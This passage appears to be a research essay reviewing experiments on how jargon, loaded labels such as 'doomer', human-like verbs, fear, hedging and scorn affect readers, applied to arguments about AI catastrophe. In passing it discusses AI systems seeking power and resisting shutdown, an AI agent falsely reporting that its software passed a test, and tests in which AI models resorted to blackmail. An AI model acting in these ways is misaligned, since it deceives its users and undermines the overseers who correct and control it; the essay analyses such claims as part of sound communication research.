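Cruz and Lombrozo think that even lay readers can tell when a plain explanation is missing something, but that when an explanation contains jargon, these readers assume the jargon supplies the missing part. For example, one explanation attributed bladder cancer from scented candles to changes in "base excision repair", a process cells use to mend damaged DNA. A reader who has never heard of this process may suppose that it explains how the candles cause cancer.

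To test this idea, Cruz and Lombrozo asked 1,014 people how many gaps an explanation had and how satisfying it was. Half read circular explanations and half read complete ones, and everyone read one explanation with added jargon and one without. Jargon made explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and this effect was larger for circular explanations than for complete ones. In a statistical analysis, the change in perceived gaps accounted for a little over half of the satisfaction that jargon added to circular explanations.

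Jargon made the author seem more expert whether the explanation was circular or complete, but it made only the circular explanations more satisfying. The effect is therefore unlikely to arise only because readers are more satisfied with anything they think an expert wrote. Apparent expertise could still contribute, because jargon increased it more when the explanation was circular.

Readers might also have learned something from the jargon, since someone who half-remembers chemistry lessons could get a clue from "hydrolysis". So Cruz and Lombrozo gave another 509 people circular explanations with nonsense words, made by rearranging the letters of the real terms. An explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, for example, mentioned "dryholysis" and "egenacidosis". These words still made the explanations about 0.4 points more satisfying, and perceived gaps accounted for most of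 the increase.

Real jargon had added about 0.8 points in the previous experiment. The difference may be because real terms give readers a partial clue or look more legitimate than scrambled ones, although the two experiments used different people.

Another 1,012 people read fake social media posts with made-up jargon that sounded more natural, such as "bensatonicity". The jargon raised ratings by about 0.3 points. Each person rated only one explanation, which is closer to ordinary reading, although everyone had already seen two other posts, one with jargon and one without.

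### Telling good explanations from bad

The experiment with 1,014 people also measured how jargon affects discrimination, which is how much higher readers rate sound arguments (here, complete explanations) than flawed ones (here, circular explanations). Adding jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and left satisfaction with complete ones almost unchanged (−0.04), so the gap narrowed by about 0.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.09).

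In the first three experiments, people rated plain complete explanations about 1.6 points higher than plain circular ones, so jargon seems to have removed about half of that difference. The comparison is rough because those ratings came from separate groups of people and covered fewer topics.

Readers can also distinguish less between good and bad explanations because they rate the good ones lower. Between 2008 and 2022, Väth and colleagues had 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rate one explanation of the curse of knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding irrelevant neuroscience barely changed the bad explanation's rating (−0.04 without it and 0.07 with it) but lowered the good explanation's rating from 0.83 to 0.28. The gap shrank from 0.87 points to 0.21. The study used a single test item, and the results varied considerably from year to year, so it is much weaker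 evidence than Cruz and Lombrozo's experiment.

An experiment that tests jargon only on good explanations, or reports only an average across good and bad ones, cannot show whether jargon makes readers worse at telling them apart. Average satisfaction could rise by the same amount whether a rewrite clarifies the merits of good explanations or hides the faults of bad ones.

### Two ways to reduce the effect

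Cruz and Lombrozo tested two remedies that made people try to use what they had read. In one experiment, 508 people rated circular explanations, then spent at least 30 seconds on a follow-up question that only a complete explanation would have helped them answer. For example, people who had read about scented candles had to say how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. They then rated the original explanation again. Before the question, people rated explanations with jargon about 0.95 points more satisfying than those without. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.55 points.

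Among people who read complete explanations, the question did not detectably change how much jargon affected their satisfaction. This fits the idea that the question works by making readers notice a gap.

In the other experiment, 512 people read four circular explanations, two of them with jargon, and then explained the same phenomena in their own words. The advantage of jargon fell from about 1.08 points to 0.54.

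Both remedies roughly halved the effect of jargon, but that overstates how well they worked. After people wrote their own explanations, they rated the originals with jargon 0.42 points lower and the originals without it 0.13 points higher, even though the plain ones were just as circular as before. With the follow-up question, nearly half of the reduction came from higher ratings of plain circular explanations. Nobody rated the explanations twice without a task in between, so some of the change may have come from seeing them a second time.

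People could also use little of the jargon when they had to write an explanation themselves. Cruz and Lombrozo excluded participants who gave up, copied an answer or only mentioned having read an explanation, which left 374. Only 22.3 per cent of the explanations they wrote after reading jargon contained any jargon. Before writing, people expected to explain a phenomenon better if they had read about it in jargon. Writing lowered their ratings of the explanations with jargon by 0.42 points.

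A new group of 421 people then rated the explanations without seeing the originals. Explanations that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those written after reading a plain text, while explanations that dropped the jargon did not score reliably higher. Repeated jargon may therefore impress people who never saw the original text, although participants who remembered the terms may also have written better explanations in other ways.

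Cruz and Lombrozo also compared the ratings with writers' predictions of how others would rate their explanations. Writers underestimated their explanations whether or not they had read jargon, although Cruz and Lombrozo had expected jargon to make them overestimate. Among people who failed to reproduce the jargon, predictions made before writing barely correlated with the ratings their explanations later received (0.06). Predictions made after writing were slightly more accurate (0.16).

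### When trusting jargon is reasonable

Cruz and Lombrozo call the higher ratings "inflated", but they don't conclude that the readers were irrational. Nobody can personally check more than a small part of science. A reader who doesn't know what base excision repair is can reasonably expect that somebody does, and treat the phrase as a placeholder for that person's knowledge. The phrase itself may also be informative, since it suggests that the phenomenon is complex and has an underlying cause.

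Jargon also made people in the first three experiments more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. Cruz and Lombrozo regard this as mostly a good thing, because a lay reader is better off wanting a second opinion than feeling no need for one. The easiness effect is a worry for the same reason.

This defence works only if the jargon is genuine and relevant. The readers who saw "dryholysis" could not have known that it was neither without looking it up. Cruz and Lombrozo expect better-informed or more sceptical readers to question such words more often. In the debate about AI catastrophe, a reader who assumes that a technical term stands for something experts know may also be relying on a claim that other experts reject.

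An argument also differs from an explanation. The questions in these experiments were about why crushed candy gives off light, not whether it does. Readers of an argument about AI catastrophe have to decide whether the catastrophe is likely to happen. Irrelevant neuroscience did more to satisfy people than to convince them, so jargon may do less for a disputed argument than for an explanation of an accepted fact. But Cruz and Lombrozo suggest, without having tested it, that readers might also expect jargon to make up for other defects, such as weak evidence.

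### Two examples about AI

None of these experiments used arguments about AI catastrophe, so both of the following examples are extrapolations. Suppose a newcomer asks why an advanced AI system would seek power, and gets one of three answers:

- **Circular:** It will seek power because systems like this tend to try to gain control.
- **Circular, with jargon:** It will seek power because of instrumental convergence.
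- **With the steps:** It will choose the plan that best achieves its goal. Most plans work better with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off. So unless its goals also give it a reason not to take these things, its plan will probably include getting them.

To someone who doesn't know the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, the answer with jargon explains little more than the plain circular one. If the results for candy apply here, newcomers will find it more satisfying than the plain circular answer but less satisfying than the answer that gives the steps. AI researchers may see less difference between the two short answers, just as irrelevant neuroscience did not persuade neuroscientists.

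A specialist who gives the short answer may well have the steps in mind. The term may also mark the specialist as a member of a group, which is a separate effect. A good follow-up question would be why a system built to cure a disease would seek money. An answer that includes the steps lets newcomers reply. It also shows them that Thorstad's bank robbery example depends on the system's goals giving it no reason to hold back.

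A sceptic can make the same mistake. Suppose the newcomer asks why a language model could not carry out a long plan to take control from people:

- **Circular:** It could not, because systems like this are unable to see a long plan through.
- **Circular, with jargon:** It could not, because it is autoregressive.
- **With the steps:** It produces its output one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before. Every piece could contain a mistake, and later pieces build on that mistake. Over a long plan, the mistakes will pile up until the plan fails.

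"Autoregressive" means only that the model generates each piece of output from the earlier ones. The word does not explain why such a model would be unable to follow a plan. A newcomer might still mistake it for an explanation, as readers did with "charged leptons".

The version with the steps is easier to test than the one that only says "autoregressive", because it gives readers a reason to ask whether the system can correct its mistakes. If a plan had 100 steps and each had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, the plan would succeed about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the hundredth power). But this assumes that the mistakes are independent and that the system never corrects them. A system that checks and revises its work could do much better, and the long tasks that AI agents now complete suggest that they correct some of their mistakes.

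## What do in-group words and loaded labels do to readers?

Specialist words can make outsiders feel that a subject isn't for them. It is less clear whether such words also persuade the people who use them. People who fear AI catastrophe and people who dismiss it each have an in-group vocabulary, words that mark the user as a member of the community. Many of these words also shorten a long idea or build a conclusion into a name.

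### Shortening an idea

In 2012, Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph on which any pair of values is possible. The term gives specialists a quick reply to the objection that a truly intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so a writer who cites it as a reason to expect AI systems to have bad goals still has to show that such goals are likely.

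"Foom" is a name for the claim that an AI system able to improve itself would quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected slower and more widely shared progress, debated the idea on a blog in 2008. The word imitates the sound of something bursting into flame, so it makes the change sound sudden, which Hanson disputed.

"P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, written in the notation of probability theory. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler was a sceptic, and argued in 2010 that an organisation that raises money by warning of doom is a poor source for estimates of p(doom). People who took the risk seriously later adopted the term, and it reached the news in 2023.

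The term "p(doom)" is less precise than it looks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating its probability. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave two estimates that could each be called his p(doom): about 50 per cent for humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20 per cent for a takeover by AI.

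People may also leave out a condition when they state their p(doom). Suppose two people both think superhuman AI has a 25 per cent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. One may report a p(doom) of 40 per cent and the other 10 per cent (0.25 × 0.4), although they agree on both estimates. Isaac King argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that compressing an idea into one term helps only when everyone agrees on what the term means.

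Defenders of the term reply that a rough number is still useful when people disagree widely. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark put the figure above 90 per cent and the policy writer Dean Ball put it below 0.1 per cent. Different definitions are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

### Showing who belongs

Some commentators think that quoting a p(doom) mainly shows that someone belongs to a group that has thought seriously about AI risk. If so, the term may also remind other readers that they are outside it.

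Hillary Shulman and colleagues tested how jargon affects outsiders in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020). They used the same 650 people and the same three paragraphs as Bullock and colleagues, but asked how readers saw themselves. People who had read jargon identified less with the science community, reported less interest in science and felt they understood it less well. They also felt less qualified to discuss it, according to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020).

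The researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions, so the jargon versions probably caused these differences. It is less certain that a weaker sense of belonging caused the loss of interest, since readers answered all these questions in one sitting. The experiment also didn't test whether the effect lasts.

In Social Science Space's *Jargon May Be Even Worse for Communicating Complexity Than You Thought* (2020), Shulman said that participants chose not to look at the definitions of the jargon terms. The experiment therefore can't show whether reading them would have helped, though reports of the study often add that jargon did this harm even when the terms were defined.

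The two versions differed in more than jargon. The surgical robot worked through "AI integration" in one and "programming" in the other. Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests* (2020) quotes a sentence that called bioprinting "one of the most exciting innovations" in the jargon version but only "an exciting innovation" in the plain one. These differences are small, and the one about bioprinting should have made the jargon version more interesting, but they show how easily a plain rewrite can change a claim.

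Jargon may put people off less when they badly want the information. Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, gave 393 people texts about flood risk, federal emergency policy or COVID-19. Jargon made the texts on the first two topics harder to read and less persuasive, but it had no effect on the COVID-19 texts. This may be because COVID-19 was urgent, which is why the researchers chose it, or because people in 2020 heard its vocabulary every day. On either explanation, jargon would be especially likely to put off newcomers who find AI catastrophe remote and its vocabulary strange.

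Writers who feel insecure about their position seem especially likely to use jargon. Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky reported nine studies of this in 2020. According to Columbia Business School's summary, two of them examined the titles of 64,000 dissertations and master's theses, and found more complex language and more acronyms in those from lower-ranked universities. That is only a correlation, but four experiments with 1,500 people found that giving someone lower status made them use more jargon. Three more, with over 1,100 people, found that this happened because they cared more about how the audience would judge them than about being clear. *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use* (Galinsky, Brown and Anicich, 2024) found that academics used more jargon in the titles of conference posters if their institution ranked lower,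 and also if they ranked lower among their co-authors.

A newcomer to a forum about AI risk may use more of its vocabulary than a respected member does, so a reader who treats fluent use of words like "foom" as a sign of expertise could easily be wrong.

### Do insiders prefer their own words?

Neither line of research shows that a community rates a text higher for using its vocabulary. Shulman and colleagues studied members of the general public, and Brown and colleagues mainly studied people choosing their words. Matthew Warren, editor of the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, noted that it was still unclear whether jargon convinces an audience of the speaker's status or the audience sees through it.

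Physics Today reports that jargon can make communication between professionals more precise, credible and persuasive. Shulman admitted to Social Science Space that she probably overuses jargon in academic papers to signal belonging and intelligence to reviewers. These are impressions from experienced people, not test results. Brown also mentions research in which audiences were more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status person used them, so the right vocabulary may not be enough to make a writer credible.

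In the experiments on irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless mathematics, the added material did not impress experts. But it contributed nothing to the texts, so their reaction reveals little about how insiders react to words they consider apt. The relevant insiders may also be a smaller group than AI experts as a whole, since *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a survey in which AI experts varied in their exposure to the main ideas about AI safety.

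A proper test would give insiders and outsiders the same argument in two versions, one with "my p(doom) is 20 per cent" and the other with "I think there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction". Even these versions differ slightly in meaning, because "doom" may cover more than extinction.

### Conclusions built into a name

"Doomer" was used on internet forums about oil running out before people applied it to pessimists about AI. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the word turns a belief about evidence into an identity, which people defend more stubbornly than a belief. The word also resembles "boomer", which younger people use to dismiss older ones. Its meaning is also unclear. The writer had assumed it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80 per cent, but people at a party gave various definitions. The post suggests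 "AI pessimist" instead.

Calling someone a "doomer" suggests that their outlook explains their belief and that nobody needs to answer their argument. Calling the argument "science fiction" has a similar effect. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' views about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes two speakers who traced the fear to fiction and culture, one who traced it to status anxiety, and one who compared talk of doom to a new religion. The last speaker gave a reason that someone could check, that believers invent a mechanism when asked for one, but readers don't get that reason from the religion label alone.

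Labels for sceptics can be just as loaded. The same study counts six speakers who blamed complacency and denial for delaying work on AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a 2021 paper by computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called "AI Risk Denialism". "Denialism" usually means rejecting well-established facts, such as climate change, so the word implies that the evidence for AI risk is conclusive.

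"Just autocomplete" combines a fact with a conclusion. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, as autocomplete does. The word "just" implies that a system trained this way can't do anything more impressive or dangerous, which is the claim that needs an argument. Predicting the next line of a proof or a computer program can be very hard, and AI systems now prove theorems and complete long software tasks. A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that such systems will seek power, but the label doesn't support that doubt.

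The complaint about "doomer" is plausible, but it is based on argument rather than an experiment with readers. Researchers have tested another kind of loaded wording more directly.

### An experiment on human-like language

Critics of anthropomorphic language, which describes machines in human terms, fear that verbs such as "thinks" and "decides" make AI seem more capable than it is. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language changes readers' opinions.

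They took excerpts from three published articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The articles were mostly neutral explainers. They then edited each set into two versions of seven to eight pages. The human-like version presented AI as the one acting and used verbs that people usually apply to humans. The other version presented AI as a tool or used more mechanical verbs. For example, the human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

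A fifth packet, called Doomsday, tested whether a single reading session could change anyone's mind. It contained unedited excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report on tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

Americans with no background in computer science answered questions about AI, read one randomly assigned packet, then answered questions again. The researchers excluded people who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 of 900, including 97 who had read the Doomsday packet. The table gives the average change on three five-point scales.

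| Opinion | Language models, human-like | Language models, mechanical | Recommendation systems, human-like | Recommendation systems, mechanical | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| Safety testing works | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |

The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers. They compared the versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, with both technologies combined, the data were about 4 to 9 times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had one. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers,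 was inconclusive.

That evidence is weaker against small effects than it looks. The calculation assumed that if wording mattered, it would typically move answers by about half a point on a five-point scale, which is more than the Doomsday packet did. When the researchers assumed effects half that size, only 2 of the 13 outcomes for language models still clearly favoured no effect, down from 7. For recommendation systems, the number fell from 10 to 3. For language models, the result on losing control of AI was inconclusive even under the original assumption. The experiment therefore makes a large immediate effect unlikely, but a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading, is still possible.

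Agreement about losing control fell because people judged stronger statements after reading than before. They went from mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions, to ones such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group but least among people who read the Doomsday packet, which may mean that this packet increased worry.

The Doomsday packet had its clearest effect on whether people thought AI was good for society, a question that was the same both times. Its readers also became less confident in safety testing. The questions about testing changed, but confidence rose in the other four groups, so the new questions are unlikely to explain the fall.

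Hou and colleagues suggest that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its language. The experiment can't establish this, because the Doomsday packet differed from the others in topic, evidence and tone, which included a warning that the clock was ticking. A calm version of the same articles would have helped to separate the effect of tone from the effect of substance.

People also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before reading and a different one afterward. Those who read the Doomsday packet used more human-like language the second time, which the researchers call strong evidence that the packet affected how people write about AI. But the Bayes factor was 2.7, below the researchers' threshold of 3 for even moderate evidence, and the change in pictures could also have affected the language people used.

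### Are "wants" and "deceives" style or substance?

If verbs like "want" are only style, a writer can remove them from an argument about AI catastrophe without weakening it. The strongest case for this view starts with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that treating a chess computer as if it had beliefs and desires is often the best way to predict its moves. Someone who says the computer wants to protect its queen is predicting what it will do, not claiming that it has feelings. Similarly, "some AI systems will want power" can become "some AI systems will keep choosing actions that give them more control, and will find another way when one is blocked". The same evidence would count for or against both versions, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a machine to feel anything.

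The verb "deceives" can change what a sentence claims as well as its tone. Suppose an AI agent reports that its software passed a test when it actually failed. "The report was false" is compatible with an ordinary mistake, while "the agent deceived its user" implies that the agent made the false report because doing so served some goal. If so, false reports should be more common when they help the agent and when nobody is likely to check. A writer who replaces "deceived" with "was wrong" to sound neutral therefore drops a claim, and one who makes the opposite change adds a claim that needs evidence.

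Critics of human-like language reason similarly. Hou and colleagues cite the objection that "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, suggests that the model perceives things. Some of their own edits also changed what the text claimed. In one version, recommendation systems were "strongly influencing" what people buy, while in the other, companies used the systems to influence what people buy. That change could greatly affect who is to blame, but readers' answers about blame hardly differed between the versions.

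People who work on AI disagree about whether an AI system is more like a passive tool or a humanlike "digital mind". *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which draws on an analysis of millions of news articles and social media posts and on interviews with 57 AI professionals, identifies this as one of three main debates. Replacing every "wants" with "is used to" would therefore also take a side, because it describes the system as a tool, which has no goals of its own that could conflict with its user's.

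Each view is right about some uses. If a description of the system's behaviour can replace "wants" without losing any predictions, the word is only presentation. Otherwise, it is part of the substance. By this test, "deceives" usually carries more substance than "wants", because it includes a claim about why the system produced a false statement.

### When plain words mislead

"Evil robots" is plainer than "misaligned AI", but it can mislead readers. "Evil" suggests malice, while the argument is about systems that pursue the wrong goal and for which power is useful. Most of these systems are software, not the metal bodies that "robots" suggests. Readers may therefore object that machines can't hate people, or that a robot would be easy to outrun. Even if true, neither objection affects the argument. "Misaligned" avoids these misunderstandings but needs explaining.

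Shulman accepts that jargon can convey nuance, but only to people who already know it. She told Social Science Space that translating science does harm only when it is done badly. The astrophysicist and novelist Alan Lightman told Physics Today that writers can almost always say something technical in a non-technical way, and that they can use a term as shorthand once they have defined it.

The 2020 experiment isn't evidence against that advice, because its definitions appeared only when readers moved the cursor. A writer could instead define the term in the sentence itself, as in "a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend".

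## Does an alarmed, certain or scornful tone cost a writer credibility?

Alarm and scorn probably make a writer somewhat less credible, but the writing can still persuade people. The effect of certainty is harder to assess, because changing how sure a writer sounds usually changes the claim too. Readers mostly accept a writer who gives a range of figures, but are less forgiving of one who says only that the figure might be wrong.

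### How fear persuades

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by stressing a threat. Most of the research concerns health campaigns. In the best-known theory, Witte's extended parallel process model of 1992, readers first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. Readers who think they have a workable response act to reduce the danger, while the others act to reduce their fear. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who decide that they can text safely. Someone who is frightened by an article about AI catastrophe and has no idea what to do about it might similarly decide that the danger is science fiction.

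*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 participants. On average, fear appeals moved people's intentions or behaviour 0.31 standard deviations further towards the recommended action than a milder message or no message did. The effect was 0.35 when the message explained that the action works and 0.18 when it didn't. Assuring people that they could take the action made no detectable difference, although the theory behind fear appeals treats that as important too.

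Fear appeals seldom seem to backfire. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, found an average effect of 0.29 across 248 samples, and no circumstances in which fear appeals did harm. They also found no support for the old idea that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones. *Threatening communication*, however, found that threat had an effect only when efficacy was high. It covers only six studies, chosen because they varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour.

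Six studies are not many, but few researchers measure what people go on to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

These averages are a poor guide to AI catastrophe. About 80 per cent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health, where a reader can often do something useful alone, such as get vaccinated. Messages about the environment or society had an average effect of 0.06, based on 11 comparisons, though some personal topics, such as dental hygiene (0.10), had effects almost as small. A reader who fears AI catastrophe can support a law or write to a politician, but has to rely on other people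 to do the rest of the work of preventing it.

These comparisons also vary content along with tone. A fear appeal usually gives people more information about the threat than a mild message does, and much more than no message. Tannenbaum and colleagues describe two versions of a breast cancer message that come closer to differing only in presentation. Both said that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease, but one added "You also run that risk!" Most of this research measured whether people accepted the advice, so it provides little evidence of whether they trusted the writer.

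### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

Johanna Roniger tested the effect of tone on views of AI risk for a master's dissertation at Oxford. The 1,200 Americans in her experiment each read one of three articles, except for a control group, which read none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused or lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

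The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a seven-point scale, 9 per cent of the fearful article's readers gave the risk the highest rating, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. If the four groups were the same size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. The share of the fearful article's readers who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

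Readers also found the alarming article less credible, but it still changed their view of the risk more. In Roniger's analysis, the fear it aroused increased perceived risk, and the loss of credibility only partly offset that increase.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were too small to be reliable. The hopeful article increased support most on average, apparently because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. This fits the finding that fear appeals do better when they include evidence that the response works. The fearful article, however, had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

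Roniger used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone could explain any of these results. Roniger wrote all three to keep them comparable, but accepts that they differed in other ways. One serious confound is that they differed in what they said about promising ways to reduce the risk. People who learn about these have a good reason to think the risk is smaller, however calm or frightening the article is.

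Roniger asked people what they had felt while reading, hoping to separate the effect of emotion from that of the articles' other features. But people who already thought AI was dangerous may have felt more afraid and also found the article more credible, so we can't tell from these answers what caused what. Roniger also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses, and advises interpreting the results with some caution. Alarm plausibly raises concern and lowers credibility, but the size of either effect is very uncertain. Hou and colleagues didn't measure how credible people found the Doomsday packet in their experiment, so it doesn't show whether alarm affects credibility.

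### Ranges and vague hedges

A calm writer can still sound certain. Saying that catastrophe "will" happen is a different claim from saying that it "could", so a writer who is almost sure of it can't honestly switch to "could" just to seem reasonable. But researchers can test how people react when a writer admits uncertainty, and whether the wording matters.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments. In the first, people read an official figure for unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some read only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

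The table shows the average effects across all four experiments, which had 4,249 participants, in standard deviations.

| What the text added to the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A vague statement of uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The effect of a range on trust in the source is too small to distinguish from zero.

How uncertainty was expressed seemed to affect trust more than how much uncertainty there was. Doubling the width of the range, or replacing "somewhat" with "a lot", made no reliable difference to trust. Adding only "estimated" or "around" did not make people see the figure as less certain. In one experiment, giving a range alongside a central figure did not reliably reduce trust in the number. Writing the same information as "±99,000", or as a range with no central figure, reduced trust by a little over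 a third of a standard deviation.

These results may apply to disputed subjects too. People who disliked immigration trusted a figure for migration from the EU less than others did, but admitting uncertainty affected both groups in much the same way. The researchers also ran a field experiment with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article. Adding a range to the unemployment rate made the figure seem less certain but did not detectably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues gave 10,519 people figures about COVID-19. Adding a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

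Some people react badly to a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which 25 to 49 per cent of people, depending on the study, saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8 to 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

If these findings apply to AI, a writer should lose less trust by saying "I think the chance of catastrophe is about 10 per cent, and probably between 3 and 25 per cent" than by saying "Nobody can be sure, and the risk could be higher or lower than people think". But the experiments used official statistics about the past and present, while an estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe is a personal judgement about the future. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty. Readers may wonder how the writer arrived at the range of 3 to 25 per cent.

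Tentative wording can also help credibility. In an experiment described in *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, people accepted a health article's information more readily when it said, for example, "is presumably similar" instead of "is similar". Readers may see a "presumably" attached to one claim as careful, whereas a general warning that a figure could be wrong doesn't tell them how wrong it might be.

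Admitting uncertainty may also protect a writer's credibility if a claim later proves wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a study of messages about how well COVID-19 vaccines work. People generally lost trust in a government representative when they learned that a vaccine was less effective than they had heard, but they lost less if the original message had admitted uncertainty. Someone who announces that AI will certainly destroy humanity within five years takes a similar risk, since an error about the date could make readers doubt the rest of the argument.

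### Scorn

*Hot topics in science communication* (König and Jucks, 2019) reports an experiment on debates about health research. Some people read neutral criticism, such as "a series of methodological mistakes", while others read an aggressive version, "a series of really dumb methodological mistakes". Those who read the aggressive version found the speaker less trustworthy and the information less credible.

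Less credible speakers can be just as persuasive. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,226 Americans. Participants read an invented social media discussion about vaccination or genetically modified food, in which one person denied the scientific evidence and, in most versions, another defended it. The researchers varied whether each speaker was hostile or neutral, then measured changes in participants' attitudes and intentions.

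Hostility consistently made a speaker's message seem less competent but had little effect on how persuasive the speaker was. Most of the combined effects were smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, the smallest difference the researchers considered important. A hostile rebuttal still reduced the influence of misinformation compared with no reply, and hostile misinformation was still persuasive.

People may be able to dislike how someone argues and still consider the reasons. The experiments measured attitudes soon after a short exchange, so they can't show whether readers would avoid a scornful writer in future. The hostility was also between two strangers. An AI researcher who reads that only a fool or a coward could doubt the danger is the target of the insult and may respond differently from a bystander.

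Sympathetic readers may tolerate scorn or even like it. *Call them COVIDiots*, a study of aggressive communication during the pandemic, found that people could respond well to an aggressive style, especially when they felt close to the communicator. Schmid and Werner cite research in which people who disregarded others' feelings seemed more authentic, particularly to audiences that already sympathised with them. Praise from allies is therefore weak evidence that an article mocking "doomers", or the people who ignore them, will impress anyone else.

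### Confident dismissals of AI risk

People who dismiss AI risk make fear appeals too. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay by Soares for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Senator Ted Cruz's warning that regulation would "set the U.S. behind China" in AI. Legislators can easily act on this warning by voting against the regulation. Writers who warn of AI catastrophe usually have to recommend a harder response, because preventing it might require an international agreement.

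Absolute reassurance may reduce trust more than admitting doubt does. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* cites research in which people were more likely to distrust denials of uncertainty and claims of absolute safety than admissions of uncertainty. It adds that admitting uncertainty about a threat can make a source more credible. A sceptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe below 1 per cent and explains why may therefore seem more trustworthy than one who insists it can't happen.

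The vaccine study suggests another reason for sceptics to avoid sounding certain. Someone who wrote in 2023 that AI systems would never complete long software tasks by themselves has since been proved wrong. Readers may now doubt that person's other claims more than if the writer had only called it unlikely.

Cheerful language can also arouse suspicion. In König and Jucks (2020), *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, people giving advice in an online health forum seemed more manipulative, and their claims less credible, when they used many positive adjectives. Glowing promises about an AI future might have the same effect. In Schmid and Werner's experiments, hostility made people on both sides seem less competent but did not make their arguments much less persuasive. Mocking people who fear AI catastrophe probably has similar results. No experiment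 seems to have compared confident and cautious dismissals of AI catastrophe.

### Should advocates be moderate or blunt?

Some advocates of action on AI risk think moderate statements keep experts and officials listening. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that advocates should shift attention from catastrophe to concrete harms to mobilise the public. The University of Zurich reports that people take specific, tangible problems with AI particularly seriously.

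The opposing view comes from Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gives four reasons for advocates to talk openly about extinction:

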